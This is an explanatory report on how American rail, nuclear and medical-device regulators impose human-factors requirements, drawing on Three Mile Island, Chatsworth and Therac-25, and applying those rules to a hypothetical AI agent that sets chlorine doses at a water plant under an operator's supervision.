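# Human-factors rules for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and their use for AI-assisted operation

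## How three industries came to regulate the way people work with machines

Human factors engineering means designing equipment, tasks and procedures around what people can perceive, remember and do. Much of the work goes into the interface, which consists of the displays, alarms and controls through which a person and a machine exchange information and commands. Many American companies can treat the discipline as optional good practice, but federal agencies require it of railroads, nuclear utilities and the makers of some medical devices as a condition of approval. The agencies imposed this requirement mostly after accidents in which a trained person missed or misread something and no machine caught the mistake.

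These rules now interest people outside the three industries because of AI-assisted operation, in which an AI system advises an operator or acts under an operator's supervision. Lawmakers who worry about such systems often ask for a human in the loop, a person who takes part in, or can change, a decision that a machine also makes. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that this demand achieves little on its own. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person, machine and employer, and they offer railroads, reactors and medical devices as examples.

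Suppose an AI agent at a city water plant reads the sensors and adjusts the pumps and the chlorine dose. One operator is on shift and can approve a change, override it or stop the agent. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive in the water, and far too much can make people ill. The plant's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough to run, may rely on the operator to notice a bad dose and stop it. Stopping it would then be both a credited human action and a critical task, because failure could cause serious harm. None of the three agencies would oversee this hypothetical plant, since the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulate drinking water. But the example raises most of the questions those agencies have had to settle for locomotive cabs, control rooms and hospital wards.

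### What the agencies approve, and what binds

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the Department of Transportation, dates from 1967. Its duties include approving each railroad's plan for installing positive train control (PTC) and certifying the system. PTC brakes a train automatically to prevent certain collisions, overspeed derailments and other specified accidents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and each person at their controls. Its human factors staff review control room designs and later modifications, as *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) describes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold. It sorts them by risk into three classes and requires manufacturers of certain devices in the middle class, Class II, to test their designs with human factors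 methods.

All three agencies use both binding rules and guidance. An agency normally proposes a binding rule in public, takes comments, and then enters the final text in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that does not comply can lose its approval or pay a penalty. Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how a company can meet a binding rule. The company may use another method, but it then has to persuade the agency's reviewers that the method is good enough, so it has a strong reason to follow the guidance. Non-binding documents can also become binding. Crootof and colleagues point out that the NRC has incorporated companies' own design documents by reference into its reactor certification rules, which makes those documents binding.

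### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water escaped through it.

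A light on the control panel showed whether the valve's electric power was on. When the power went off, the operators assumed the valve had shut. The light tracked only the command sent to the valve, so the operators had to infer the valve's actual position.

The operators had other clues that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as the sign that it was open, and the reading went as high as 285°F. But that pipe normally ran hot because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat came from the valve opening briefly at the start. About a hundred alarms had also gone off within minutes, and one of the operators, Craig Faust, said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

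The operators' worst decision that morning followed from their training. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the staff judged by the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system. That level was rising, at first because a pump was adding water and the coolant was expanding as it heated up. The operators' instructors had taught them never to let the system fill completely. So when two emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, an operator switched one off and cut the other to under 100. Soon afterwards steam began to form in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank, so the core still seemed to have plenty of water. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and part of the core melted.

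The release of radiation caused no detectable harm to anyone. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The accident still led the NRC to overhaul its requirements for operator training and staffing. The NRC also issued a regulation requiring certain applicants for reactor construction permits to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The regulation also requires a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed.

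The water plant could easily repeat the original mistake. A screen that reads "chlorine pump off" looks the same whether the agent has ordered the pump off or a flow meter has detected no chlorine in the pipe.

### From the automatic coupler to Chatsworth

Long before anyone spoke of human factors, the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers on freight cars to spare workers one of the most dangerous jobs in the yard. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, reports that the rates of death and injury both rose afterward. In 1894, one railroad employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. Once the railroads had complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19. Jones blames Congress for automating a task without considering how workers dealt with the cars and with each other. That may be right, but comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of the couplers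 from that of heavier traffic or fuller reporting of injuries.

Equipment that warns a crew, or stops the train if the crew does nothing, has been in use since the early 1920s. According to the preamble to *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), much of it disappeared after the Second World War as passenger traffic shrank and railroads ran short of money. In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the FRA to study an automatic train control requirement, and it kept asking for train control measures in the decades that followed. After several studies, the FRA concluded that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost. It instead encouraged railroads to install the technology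 voluntarily, and in 2005 it issued a performance standard for those that did.

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran past a stop signal, went through a switch set against it and collided head-on with a Union Pacific freight train on a stretch of single track. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, 25 people died and more than 130 were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in January 2010 that the Metrolink engineer had been sending text messages.

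Before Chatsworth, both houses of Congress had passed different versions of a bill to require PTC. The bill was prompted partly by a 2005 collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, where a punctured tank car released chlorine gas and nine people died. The president signed it as the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, thirty-four days after Chatsworth. The act required PTC on lines with intercity or commuter passenger service, with limited exceptions, and on the largest railroads' busier freight lines wherever they carried materials poisonous to inhale. Congress later extended the original deadline of December 31, 2015, and the railroads finished at the end of 2020.

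The FRA's human factors requirements for train control predate the Chatsworth collision, though the collision is often credited with them. They go back to the voluntary standard of 2005, under which a supplier had to submit an analysis of every human-machine interface in its product. The collision led to a requirement that railroads have the equipment. This remedy differs in kind from the one after Three Mile Island, when the NRC wanted operators to have better information. A better signal doesn't help an engineer who is looking at a phone, but PTC stops the train even if he doesn't look up.

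### Therac-25 and the infusion pump

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the cases in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Their evidence is usually read as showing that three patients died of the overdoses. A fourth died of cancer soon after being injured.

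The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could deliver a weak electron beam directly, or a far stronger one through a target that turned it into X-rays. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to electrons. She was experienced and made the change within a few seconds, before the machine had finished setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the patient received the strong beam with nothing in place to weaken it. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Minor faults were common on the machine and one key cleared them, so she pressed it, and the patient received a second dose. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that would have blocked the beam, but the manufacturer had left them out of this one and relied on software.

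Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a set rate, harmed patients through many smaller incidents. By the time the FDA opened a campaign on them in 2010, it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009, including some deaths, and manufacturers had carried out 87 recalls. The reports do not establish that the pumps were the cause, so there is no firm death toll. Some pumps registered one keystroke as two, and others did not make clear to nurses which unit of measurement to enter. A nurse who enters a dose in the wrong unit has made a use error, which is an action or omission by a user that leads to a result the designer did not intend and the user did not expect. It is called a "use error" rather than a "user error" to avoid presuming that the user was at fault.

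The link between these cases and the law is less direct than it is for reactors or trains. A 1990 act let the FDA regulate how manufacturers design devices as well as how they build them. The agency's 1996 quality system regulation then required manufacturers to validate their designs against users' needs. In February 2026, a version based on the international standard ISO 13485 replaced that regulation. Most of the detail on human factors is in guidance, and the main document dates from 2016.

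### Three ways to write the rule

These histories produced three quite different kinds of law, which Crootof and colleagues compare as they stood in 2022. The FRA puts the detail into the regulation itself. Its criteria, some mandatory and some only recommended, cover details as small as the number of colors on a screen (no more than seven). They also extend beyond the cab. Companies must keep hazard logs, and the FRA recommends that they record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later check them against experience.

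The binding rules for reactors are short and require little more than a state-of-the-art control room and a program for improving procedures. The detail is in the action plan that the NRC drew up after Three Mile Island and in its 563-page design review guidelines, which cover topics from alarms to workstations and include a section on automation.

The FDA imposes even lighter requirements. For example, the manufacturer of an external cardiac compressor, a machine that presses on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, must use human factors testing to "validate that the device design and labeling are sufficient for effective use". The 2016 guidance covers how to test, and mostly describes a process of studying the users, the place of use and the interface, then trying the device out. It gives little direction on how the interface should look beyond "logical and intuitive". Crootof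 and colleagues presume that the reason is the variety of conditions in which devices are used. A reactor control room is a fixed place with licensed staff, while a medical device may have to work in a dark room, next to three similar models, or in a moving vehicle.

They acknowledge limits to the comparison. All three fields are safety-critical, with expert agencies that regulate heavily because failures injure and kill, and such costly regulation may be harder to justify where less is at stake. The examples come only from agency regulation, so they leave out other ways of governing a system, such as legislation, court doctrine or informal coordination. Some of the rules also concern machines that are complex but not automated. Their comparison calls all three "successful" without giving accident figures to support the word. It shows that an agency can write human factors into law at three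 levels of detail, but it does not establish which level prevents the most harm.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Much of this law assumes that a person will be ready to step in when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why that is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control, describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator's two remaining jobs are usually to watch the automation and to take control when it goes wrong.

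Taking manual control requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing at that moment, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

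Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Having the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and it is harder still with an AI agent whose reasons for a chlorine dose may be difficult to reconstruct even with plenty of time.

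Her paper draws on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, rather than a new experiment, so it applies better to a water plant than to a hospital ward. She supports automating some responses. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it to reach a safe state, a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

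She does reject a popular method of function allocation, the documented decision on which functions go to people, to automation or to passive physical features. The method was to list what people do better and what machines do better, then divide the work accordingly. Such a list leaves out how the two will work together and how the person will stay competent. Forty years later, Crootof and colleagues found lawmakers making the same mistake, adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses as if the strengths of each would simply combine. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the discipline itself. It argues that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, even though the engineers' own procedures and automation would fail without people who adapt.

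Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. The problem can take years to appear. When the water plant first switches on its agent, the operator will have set chlorine doses by hand for years and can tell when a number looks wrong. The operator who takes over the night shift ten years later may never have set a dose without the agent. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

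## Decide what the operator is for

What the plant wants the next generation of night-shift operators to do determines what they have to know about chlorine. Someone who only has to stop the agent in an emergency needs less practice at setting doses than someone who has to notice that a dose is 20 percent too high. The plant should define the operator's job before it designs the screens and training or sets the number of people on shift, rather than giving the operator whatever tasks are left over from automation, as Bainbridge's designer did.

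### The MABA-MABA trap

The lists of human and machine strengths that Bainbridge rejected go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. His list said that people were better at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns and improvising, while machines were better at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use "MABA-MABA trap" for lawmakers' belief that combining a human with a machine gives the strengths of both.

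Suppose the water plant's agent proposes one dangerous dose in every 1,000, and operators in a test catch nine dangerous doses out of ten. Multiplying the two error rates gives one dangerous dose in 10,000. That figure holds only if operators still catch nine out of ten on a quiet night, after hundreds of good proposals in a row, and if their misses are unrelated to the agent's errors. If a fouled sensor misled the agent and the operator is looking at the same sensor, the operator will probably miss the error too, and the true rate will be closer to one in 1,000.

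Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the person is there to do, and they list nine possible roles. A person in a corrective role improves the machine's decisions by catching errors or bias, or by allowing for circumstances the designers did not foresee. This person needs time, authority to change the result, and some evidence that does not come from the machine, such as a water sample the operator tests by hand. A person in a resilience role steps in when the system fails or has to be stopped in an emergency. This operator doesn't have to study each dose, but needs a stop control that still works if the agent fails, and needs to know what to do next.

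Some roles serve the people a decision affects. In a justificatory role, a person makes a decision more legitimate by giving reasons for it. An official who explains why software refused someone a benefit has to see the software's grounds and be free to grant the benefit anyway. Otherwise the official can only guess at the reasons for a decision that nobody in the office made. A dignitary role protects the affected person from having a machine alone decide their case, but it offers little protection if the official never hears from them.

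In an accountability role, someone takes the blame or the legal liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Anyone who has to answer for a result should have real control over it. A plant can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone by writing that the operator "remains responsible for water quality" while the agent changes the dose every minute.

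The other four roles need less power over the machine. A stand-in serves as proof that someone has acted on a problem, or represents human values in general. A person in a friction role slows decisions down, which works only if the employer accepts the delay. A "warm body" role preserves a job, and an interface role helps users deal with the system. At the water plant, a person in an interface role might answer a resident who calls about the taste.

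One operator often holds several of these roles, and they can conflict. Making the operator confirm a large dose increase twice usefully slows them down, but requiring a double confirmation for the emergency stop could kill people. A requirement that "a human shall oversee the agent" is too vague to resolve these conflicts. A more useful requirement would be that the operator must be able to stop the chlorine feed within 60 seconds without going through the agent, and that nobody expects the operator to check individual dose changes. A designer can build to that requirement, and whoever writes the safety case can see that the case must not rely on the operator routinely checking doses.

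### Functions first, then people

NRC reviewers judge a reactor company's human factors program against NUREG-0711, guidance that the agency last revised in 2012. It calls for two analyses before the company designs any screen. One, functional requirements analysis, identifies the functions needed to meet the plant's safety goals, such as removing heat from the core. For each function, the company states its purpose, the conditions in which the plant needs it, and the readings that show whether it is available, whether it is working and when it can stop. Analyzing the function of keeping the core covered with water would have shown that Three Mile Island had no instrument to tell operators whether the core was covered.

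At the water plant, one function is to kill germs before the water leaves. Operators can confirm this is working from the residual, not the speed of the chlorine pump. The residual is the chlorine still present after the water has spent time in a contact tank.

The next step is function allocation, and NUREG-0711 requires the company to consider more than who or what performs each function. If automation performs a function, someone may still have to monitor it, notice that it is failing and take over. The company also has to describe the overall role created by all the tasks it has given to people. This description should show whether the job is only a collection of tasks that were left over after automation, which can be hard to see when each task looks reasonable by itself.

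Allocating a task to "operator and automation" is still vague. The NRC's design review guidelines distinguish several levels of automation, two of which are important for an AI agent. In operation by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. In operation by exception, it acts unless a person intervenes. If the water plant's operator falls asleep, an agent that needs consent leaves the dose unchanged, while one that works by exception keeps adjusting it. Neither is always safer. For example, an unchanged dose may be too low after a storm washes dirt into the river.

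A version of this method has been binding on some reactors since April 2026, under a new set of NRC rules called Part 53. Companies can choose to seek a license under Part 53 instead of the older Parts 50 and 52, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than either. The personnel requirements are in Section 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, provides the text as of July 13, 2026.

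Paragraph (c) requires a concept of operations, a document that covers the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing and training, and how the company will manage normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and testing. Paragraph (d) requires both analyses. The allocation must describe how the company will assign each safety function to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent safety characteristics. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which clearly includes an AI agent.

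Those five options are a good checklist for the water plant. Either an operator or the agent could guard against a chlorine overdose by closing a valve. An active feature would be a separate device that cuts the pump's power when chlorine runs high. A passive feature would be a supply tank too small to hold enough chlorine to do much harm. The plant could also reduce the hazard itself by doing most of its disinfection with ultraviolet light, which adds nothing to the water.

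Paragraph (d) requires a company to describe its allocation but gives no method for choosing a good one. A company could still automate what it can and list the remaining tasks as the operator's. The requirement does let a reviewer see the result before anyone builds the control room.

### A safety case that credits no one

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility is one whose safety case credits no human action. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. To put a plant in the self-reliant class, the NRC has to find, when it approves the operating license, that the design meets the five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, which gives Section 53.800 as of June 8, 2026. In plain language:

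1. **Safety limits.** The plant meets its safety performance criteria without crediting any human action to mitigate an event.
2. **Risk assessment.** The company's systematic study of what could go wrong shows that the plant would handle each event acceptably without relying on people.
3. **Function allocation.** The two analyses from Section 53.730 show that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
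4. **Human error.** The plant's response relies only on features that credible human mistakes cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation after equipment fails.
5. **Defense in depth.** The analysis identifies no important human action that the plant needs in order to have appropriate layers of protection.

The criteria on safety limits, risk assessment and function allocation all exclude credit for human action, but they apply to different parts of the application. A designer who deletes an operator's action from the accident analysis but leaves it in the function allocation will not meet all of them.

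The human error criterion goes further, because a plant that needs no action from its operators can still be vulnerable to their mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were adding water when an operator switched one off and throttled the other. A plant with that weakness would fail the criterion even if its pumps always started correctly. The rule allows either equipment that works through its inherent characteristics or engineered protection against human failures. The defense-in-depth criterion is the loosest of the five, since the words "important" and "appropriate" leave much to the reviewer's judgment.

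Self-reliant plants still have operators, but the licensing and staffing rules are different. The NRC licenses operators and senior operators individually at interaction-dependent plants. Self-reliant plants have generally licensed reactor operators, whose license covers everyone who meets its conditions. Their employer examines them under a program that the NRC approves. The staffing plan for an interaction-dependent plant has to justify the number, positions and qualifications of its operators with human factors analyses. For a self-reliant plant, the plan has to show that there are enough operators to monitor the fueled reactors continually and that someone is responsible at all times.

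Under the eCFR text, the design must still let these operators receive plant data, send out maintenance staff promptly, carry out their part of the emergency plan immediately and shut the reactor down from where they are. The plant must also make an engineer available to help with situations that procedures and training do not cover. So the safety case no longer includes the corrective role, but the resilience and accountability roles remain.

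The NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 in October 2026. Companies can now use earlier Department of Energy or Department of War authorizations of demonstration reactors to help demonstrate the safety functions of a commercial design.

### Reactors with nobody on site

On May 1, 2026, the NRC published a proposal that goes further, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). These rules, Part 57, would cover small reactors with outputs from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, for places such as remote towns and military bases. To qualify, a company would have to show that a severe hypothetical accident would give the most exposed member of the public a dose of less than 1 rem, assuming nobody takes shelter or leaves. The reactor's fuel would also have to stay under a mass limit.

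The proposal distinguishes remote monitoring (observing plant data from outside the site boundary) from remote operation (commanding the reactor from there). It also provides for autonomous operation, which the NRC describes as performing operational and safety functions without relying on human intervention, external commands or "active control system input". Under that last condition, a reactor that stays safe because of its physics could qualify, but one that needs an AI agent to keep adjusting it to stay safe apparently could not.

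Part 57 has its own version of the two classes. An operator-independent facility would be one that needs no operator action to stay within the 1 rem criterion. This test is simpler than Part 53's five criteria because it leaves out whether an operator's mistake could make matters worse. The NRC considers such mistakes elsewhere in the proposal. Its requirement for state-of-the-art human factors in control rooms, which dates from Three Mile Island, would apply only where safety depends on an operator's action or where a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose over the limit.

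Operators at these plants would hold a general license that takes effect without an application to the NRC, and their employer would report their names once a year. They would not need a medical examination. Yet the proposal would let them depart from the license conditions in an emergency, as senior operators can at existing plants, because the NRC says it "cannot predict every possible scenario". It does not expect these operators to perform any safety function, but it wants someone with authority there in case it is wrong.

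According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the rule could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet of reactors. Under the proposal, a company would no longer have to meet fixed staffing numbers, but would need NRC approval for a staffing plan supported by human factors analyses. A company that wanted one operator for ten reactors would presumably have to justify that in its plan. The average workload would be a poor guide to whether one operator is enough, because ten identical reactors may need almost no attention for months, until a storm or a bad software update affects all of them within the same hour.

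One provision of Part 57 would accept either a person or a machine as a safeguard. The older rules in Part 50 do not let a reactor change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as a grid operator's request for more power. Part 57 would allow this if the plant has suitable safeguards, which could be automated controls, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can intervene at once. Bainbridge's account of vigilance suggests that the person is by far the weakest of these safeguards, at least on a reactor where requests are frequent and trouble is rare.

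Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, set a deadline of November 23, 2026 for the final rule. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described the amendment on demonstration reactors as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal less than a month before its deadline, and anyone using the details above should check them against a final text.

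### Software that a clinician can check

The NRC relaxes its rules for operators when a plant does not need them. American law on medical software, by contrast, relaxes the rules for the software when a person can judge its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so device regulation does not apply to it.

The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or certain other signals and patterns. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on that recommendation. This last condition describes a corrective role for the professional, who needs the independent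 review to carry it out.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the test. The agency looks for a plain-language account of what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well the maker has validated it. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a clinician would not have time for the review. The new guidance is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if it meets the other conditions.

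The test's weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends and discloses. A busy doctor may never open the explanation, and a general description of a neural network's training data would not help a doctor work out why the network recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

A water plant could pass a similar test more easily, because operators can check a chlorine dose by hand. The pounds of chlorine needed per day equal the flow in millions of gallons per day, times the dose in milligrams per liter, times 8.34. At 10 million gallons per day and 2 milligrams per liter, that is about 167 pounds. If an agent displays the flow, the dose and the latest chlorine residual, the operator can spot a gross error within a minute or so. If the agent changes the dose every minute, the operator has no time to check it, and the plant should not claim that anyone is reviewing the dose.

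### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes no such allowance for a person's judgment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design every high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

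The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so it would probably cover an agent that sets chlorine doses in a European city. These obligations were originally due to apply to the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but amendments to the Act in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the amendments moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

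Article 14 is more useful than a simple requirement for a human in the loop, because it names the powers the overseer must have, and these suit the corrective and resilience roles. But it does not make the company state which harms the overseer is supposed to prevent, or show that a person could prevent them in the time available. A plant could provide a good stop button and still have a safety case that depends on someone pressing it within ten seconds at 4 a.m. Stopping the chlorine feed also doesn't always put the water plant in a safe state, because it is safe during an overdose but at other times sends untreated water to the city.

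### The five criteria at the water plant

The criteria in Section 53.800 are a quick way to find out how much a safety case depends on its operator, even for a water plant, to which the section does not apply. In the plant as first described, the agent sets the dose and the operator is there to stop a bad one. Suppose the owners then add a second chlorine sensor, wired to a simple cutoff device that the agent cannot alter. The device stops the chlorine pump when the level is too high and closes the plant's outlet when the level is too low. Tanks in the city hold enough treated water for twelve hours.

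| Criterion | Operator stops bad doses | With the independent cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Fails: only the operator prevents an overdose | Passes for overdoses; fails if treatment is down for more than twelve hours |
| Risk assessment | Fails: without the operator, nothing ends the event | Same result, if the study covers power cuts and faulty sensors |
| Function allocation | Fails: the operator has the job of stopping a bad dose | Passes for stopping the dose; fails for restoring the supply |
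| Human error | Fails: the operator can approve a bad dose or give the agent a bad instruction | Fails while a technician can miscalibrate the sensor or leave the cutoff switched off |
| Defense in depth | Fails: the operator is the only layer independent of the agent | Probably passes for overdoses; fails if someone has to warn the public |

The original plant fails all five criteria, and making the agent more accurate would not be enough for it to pass. If the owners removed the operator from the safety case and credited the agent instead, the plant would still fail the one on human error, because anyone who can change the agent's instructions can disable the protection. The criteria exclude reliance on people, but meeting them would not by itself make an AI system reliable enough to replace people.

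The cutoff solves most of the overdose problem, but the tanks can still run dry. The city would then have no water for hospitals or fire hoses, and falling pressure could let dirt into the pipes. Someone has to restore treatment before that happens, so the redesigned plant would still belong in the interaction-dependent class. Before the redesign, the operator had to watch a screen all night for a bad dose that might come once in several years, with perhaps minutes to react. Now the operator responds to an alarm and has twelve hours to restore treatment, which is long enough to test a sample, call an engineer and run the pumps by hand.

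## Write the interface requirements

With the independent cutoff in place, the water plant's operator still has to respond to alarms and restore treatment when it stops. Suppose the owners also let the agent change the dose by up to 0.5 milligrams per liter on its own, but require the operator's approval for anything larger. The operator then needs a screen that lets them judge a proposal well at 3 a.m., after weeks in which every proposal was sensible.

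The plant could write its requirements for that screen in the style of a railroad regulation, a reactor rule or medical device guidance. These styles differ mainly in how much they let the designer decide.

### Appendix E, from memory limits to keyboards

The FRA's criteria are in Appendix E to Part 236 of the Code of Federal Regulations' railroad rules, *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*. The text in force on June 11, 2026 dates from 2010. Appendix E applies to anyone who specifies requirements for a safety-critical train control product and to the engineers who design it. It also counts people who repair the equipment as operators. At the water plant, that would include the technician who calibrates the chlorine sensor.

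Appendix E requires designers to keep the operator active, and much of the rest deals with the limits of attention and memory. Similar objects on a screen must respond in the same way to the same action. A design that used one gesture to dismiss a message on one page and to approve a dose on another would break this rule. Designers must also combine information to suit the decisions operators make, and present it in the form that takes the least time to understand. They must test any decision aid for a clear benefit, such as time saved or better decisions. An AI agent that recommends doses is a decision aid, so a similar rule for water plants would require its supplier to show such a benefit.

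The operator should never have to remember more than three chunks of information at once. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit, like the area code of a phone number. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) puts the usual limit at about four, so the FRA's limit of three leaves a small margin. Compliance can be hard to check because the number of chunks depends on the operator's experience. A new operator who has to carry the flow, dose, chlorine residual and tank level from one page to another is remembering four chunks, while an experienced one may remember them as a single familiar pattern. Putting all four values on one page avoids this problem because the operator no longer has to remember them.

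Designers must also anticipate errors and catch them before they spread through the system. They must place displays close to the controls that affect them, group similar controls, and arrange controls in their expected order of use. A safety-critical control must require more than one positive action to activate. The FRA's example is a gearshift that needs two movements to go into reverse. A hinged cover over an emergency stop button would probably meet this requirement and still allow a fast stop, since lifting the cover and pressing the button are two actions that together take about a second.

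Under the paragraph on managing information in Appendix E, the luminance of text and background, the light each gives off toward the viewer, must differ by at least 35 candelas per square meter. The display should also be capable of a contrast of 3:1, and preferably 7:1. Text at 40 candelas per square meter on a background of 5 meets both figures, with a contrast of 8:1. If sunlight on the glass adds 50 to each, the difference is still 35, but the contrast falls to 90:55, or about 1.6:1, and the text becomes hard to read. Appendix E does not specify the lighting for the measurement, so the buyer should specify it.

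Displays must work in monochrome first. Designers may then add color if it helps with a task, but only to repeat something the display already shows in another way. This protects the roughly one man in twelve who has trouble telling some colors apart. A group of displays may use no more than seven colors. Warnings must be as alarming as the danger justifies. Text must be short and simple, with complete words where possible.

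Some of this detail is unclear. Appendix E requires designers to put critical information in the center of the operator's field of view by placing urgent items in the upper left corner. These two instructions conflict unless the screen is mounted low and to the operator's right.

### What reactor operators must be able to see

Section 53.730(b), as it appeared in the eCFR on July 13, 2026, lists what a new reactor's operators must be able to see. It specifies no colors or contrast ratios, leaving the appearance to the designer. Most of the list is easy to adapt to the water plant.

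| What a reactor under Part 53 must provide | Equivalent at the water plant |
|---|---|
| A minimum set of readings that define the plant's safety status, with their full range, their trends and a warning as they approach limits | Flow, dose, chlorine residual and hours of water left in the tanks |
| Automatic indication of which safety systems are operable and which are bypassed | Whether the independent cutoff is switched on |
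| Direct indication of whether equipment can do its safety job, such as the position of a relief valve | Measured flow in the chlorine pipe and the position of the outlet valve |
| Instruments that measure, record and display key readings, including possible damage to the reactor core | A chlorine sensor that stays on scale during an overdose |
| Leak detection in systems that pass through safety barriers | A leak detector on the chlorine feed line |
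| Monitoring of radiation inside the plant in normal and accident conditions | A chlorine gas monitor in the storage room |
| At self-reliant plants, operating data and the means to send out staff and carry out the emergency plan | Live readings and a direct line to the on-call engineer |

In the redesigned water plant, a technician could leave the cutoff switched off after maintenance. The indication of bypassed systems addresses this weakness, and because it has to be automatic, it does not depend on the same technician remembering to hang a tag. The words "full range" also matter, because a chlorine sensor that stops at 5 milligrams per liter gives the same reading at 50 as at 5.

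The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) add detail on how an interface should look, but they are nonbinding guidance. The automation section of the third revision (July 2020) is closer to a specification for an AI agent's screen than anything in Appendix E.

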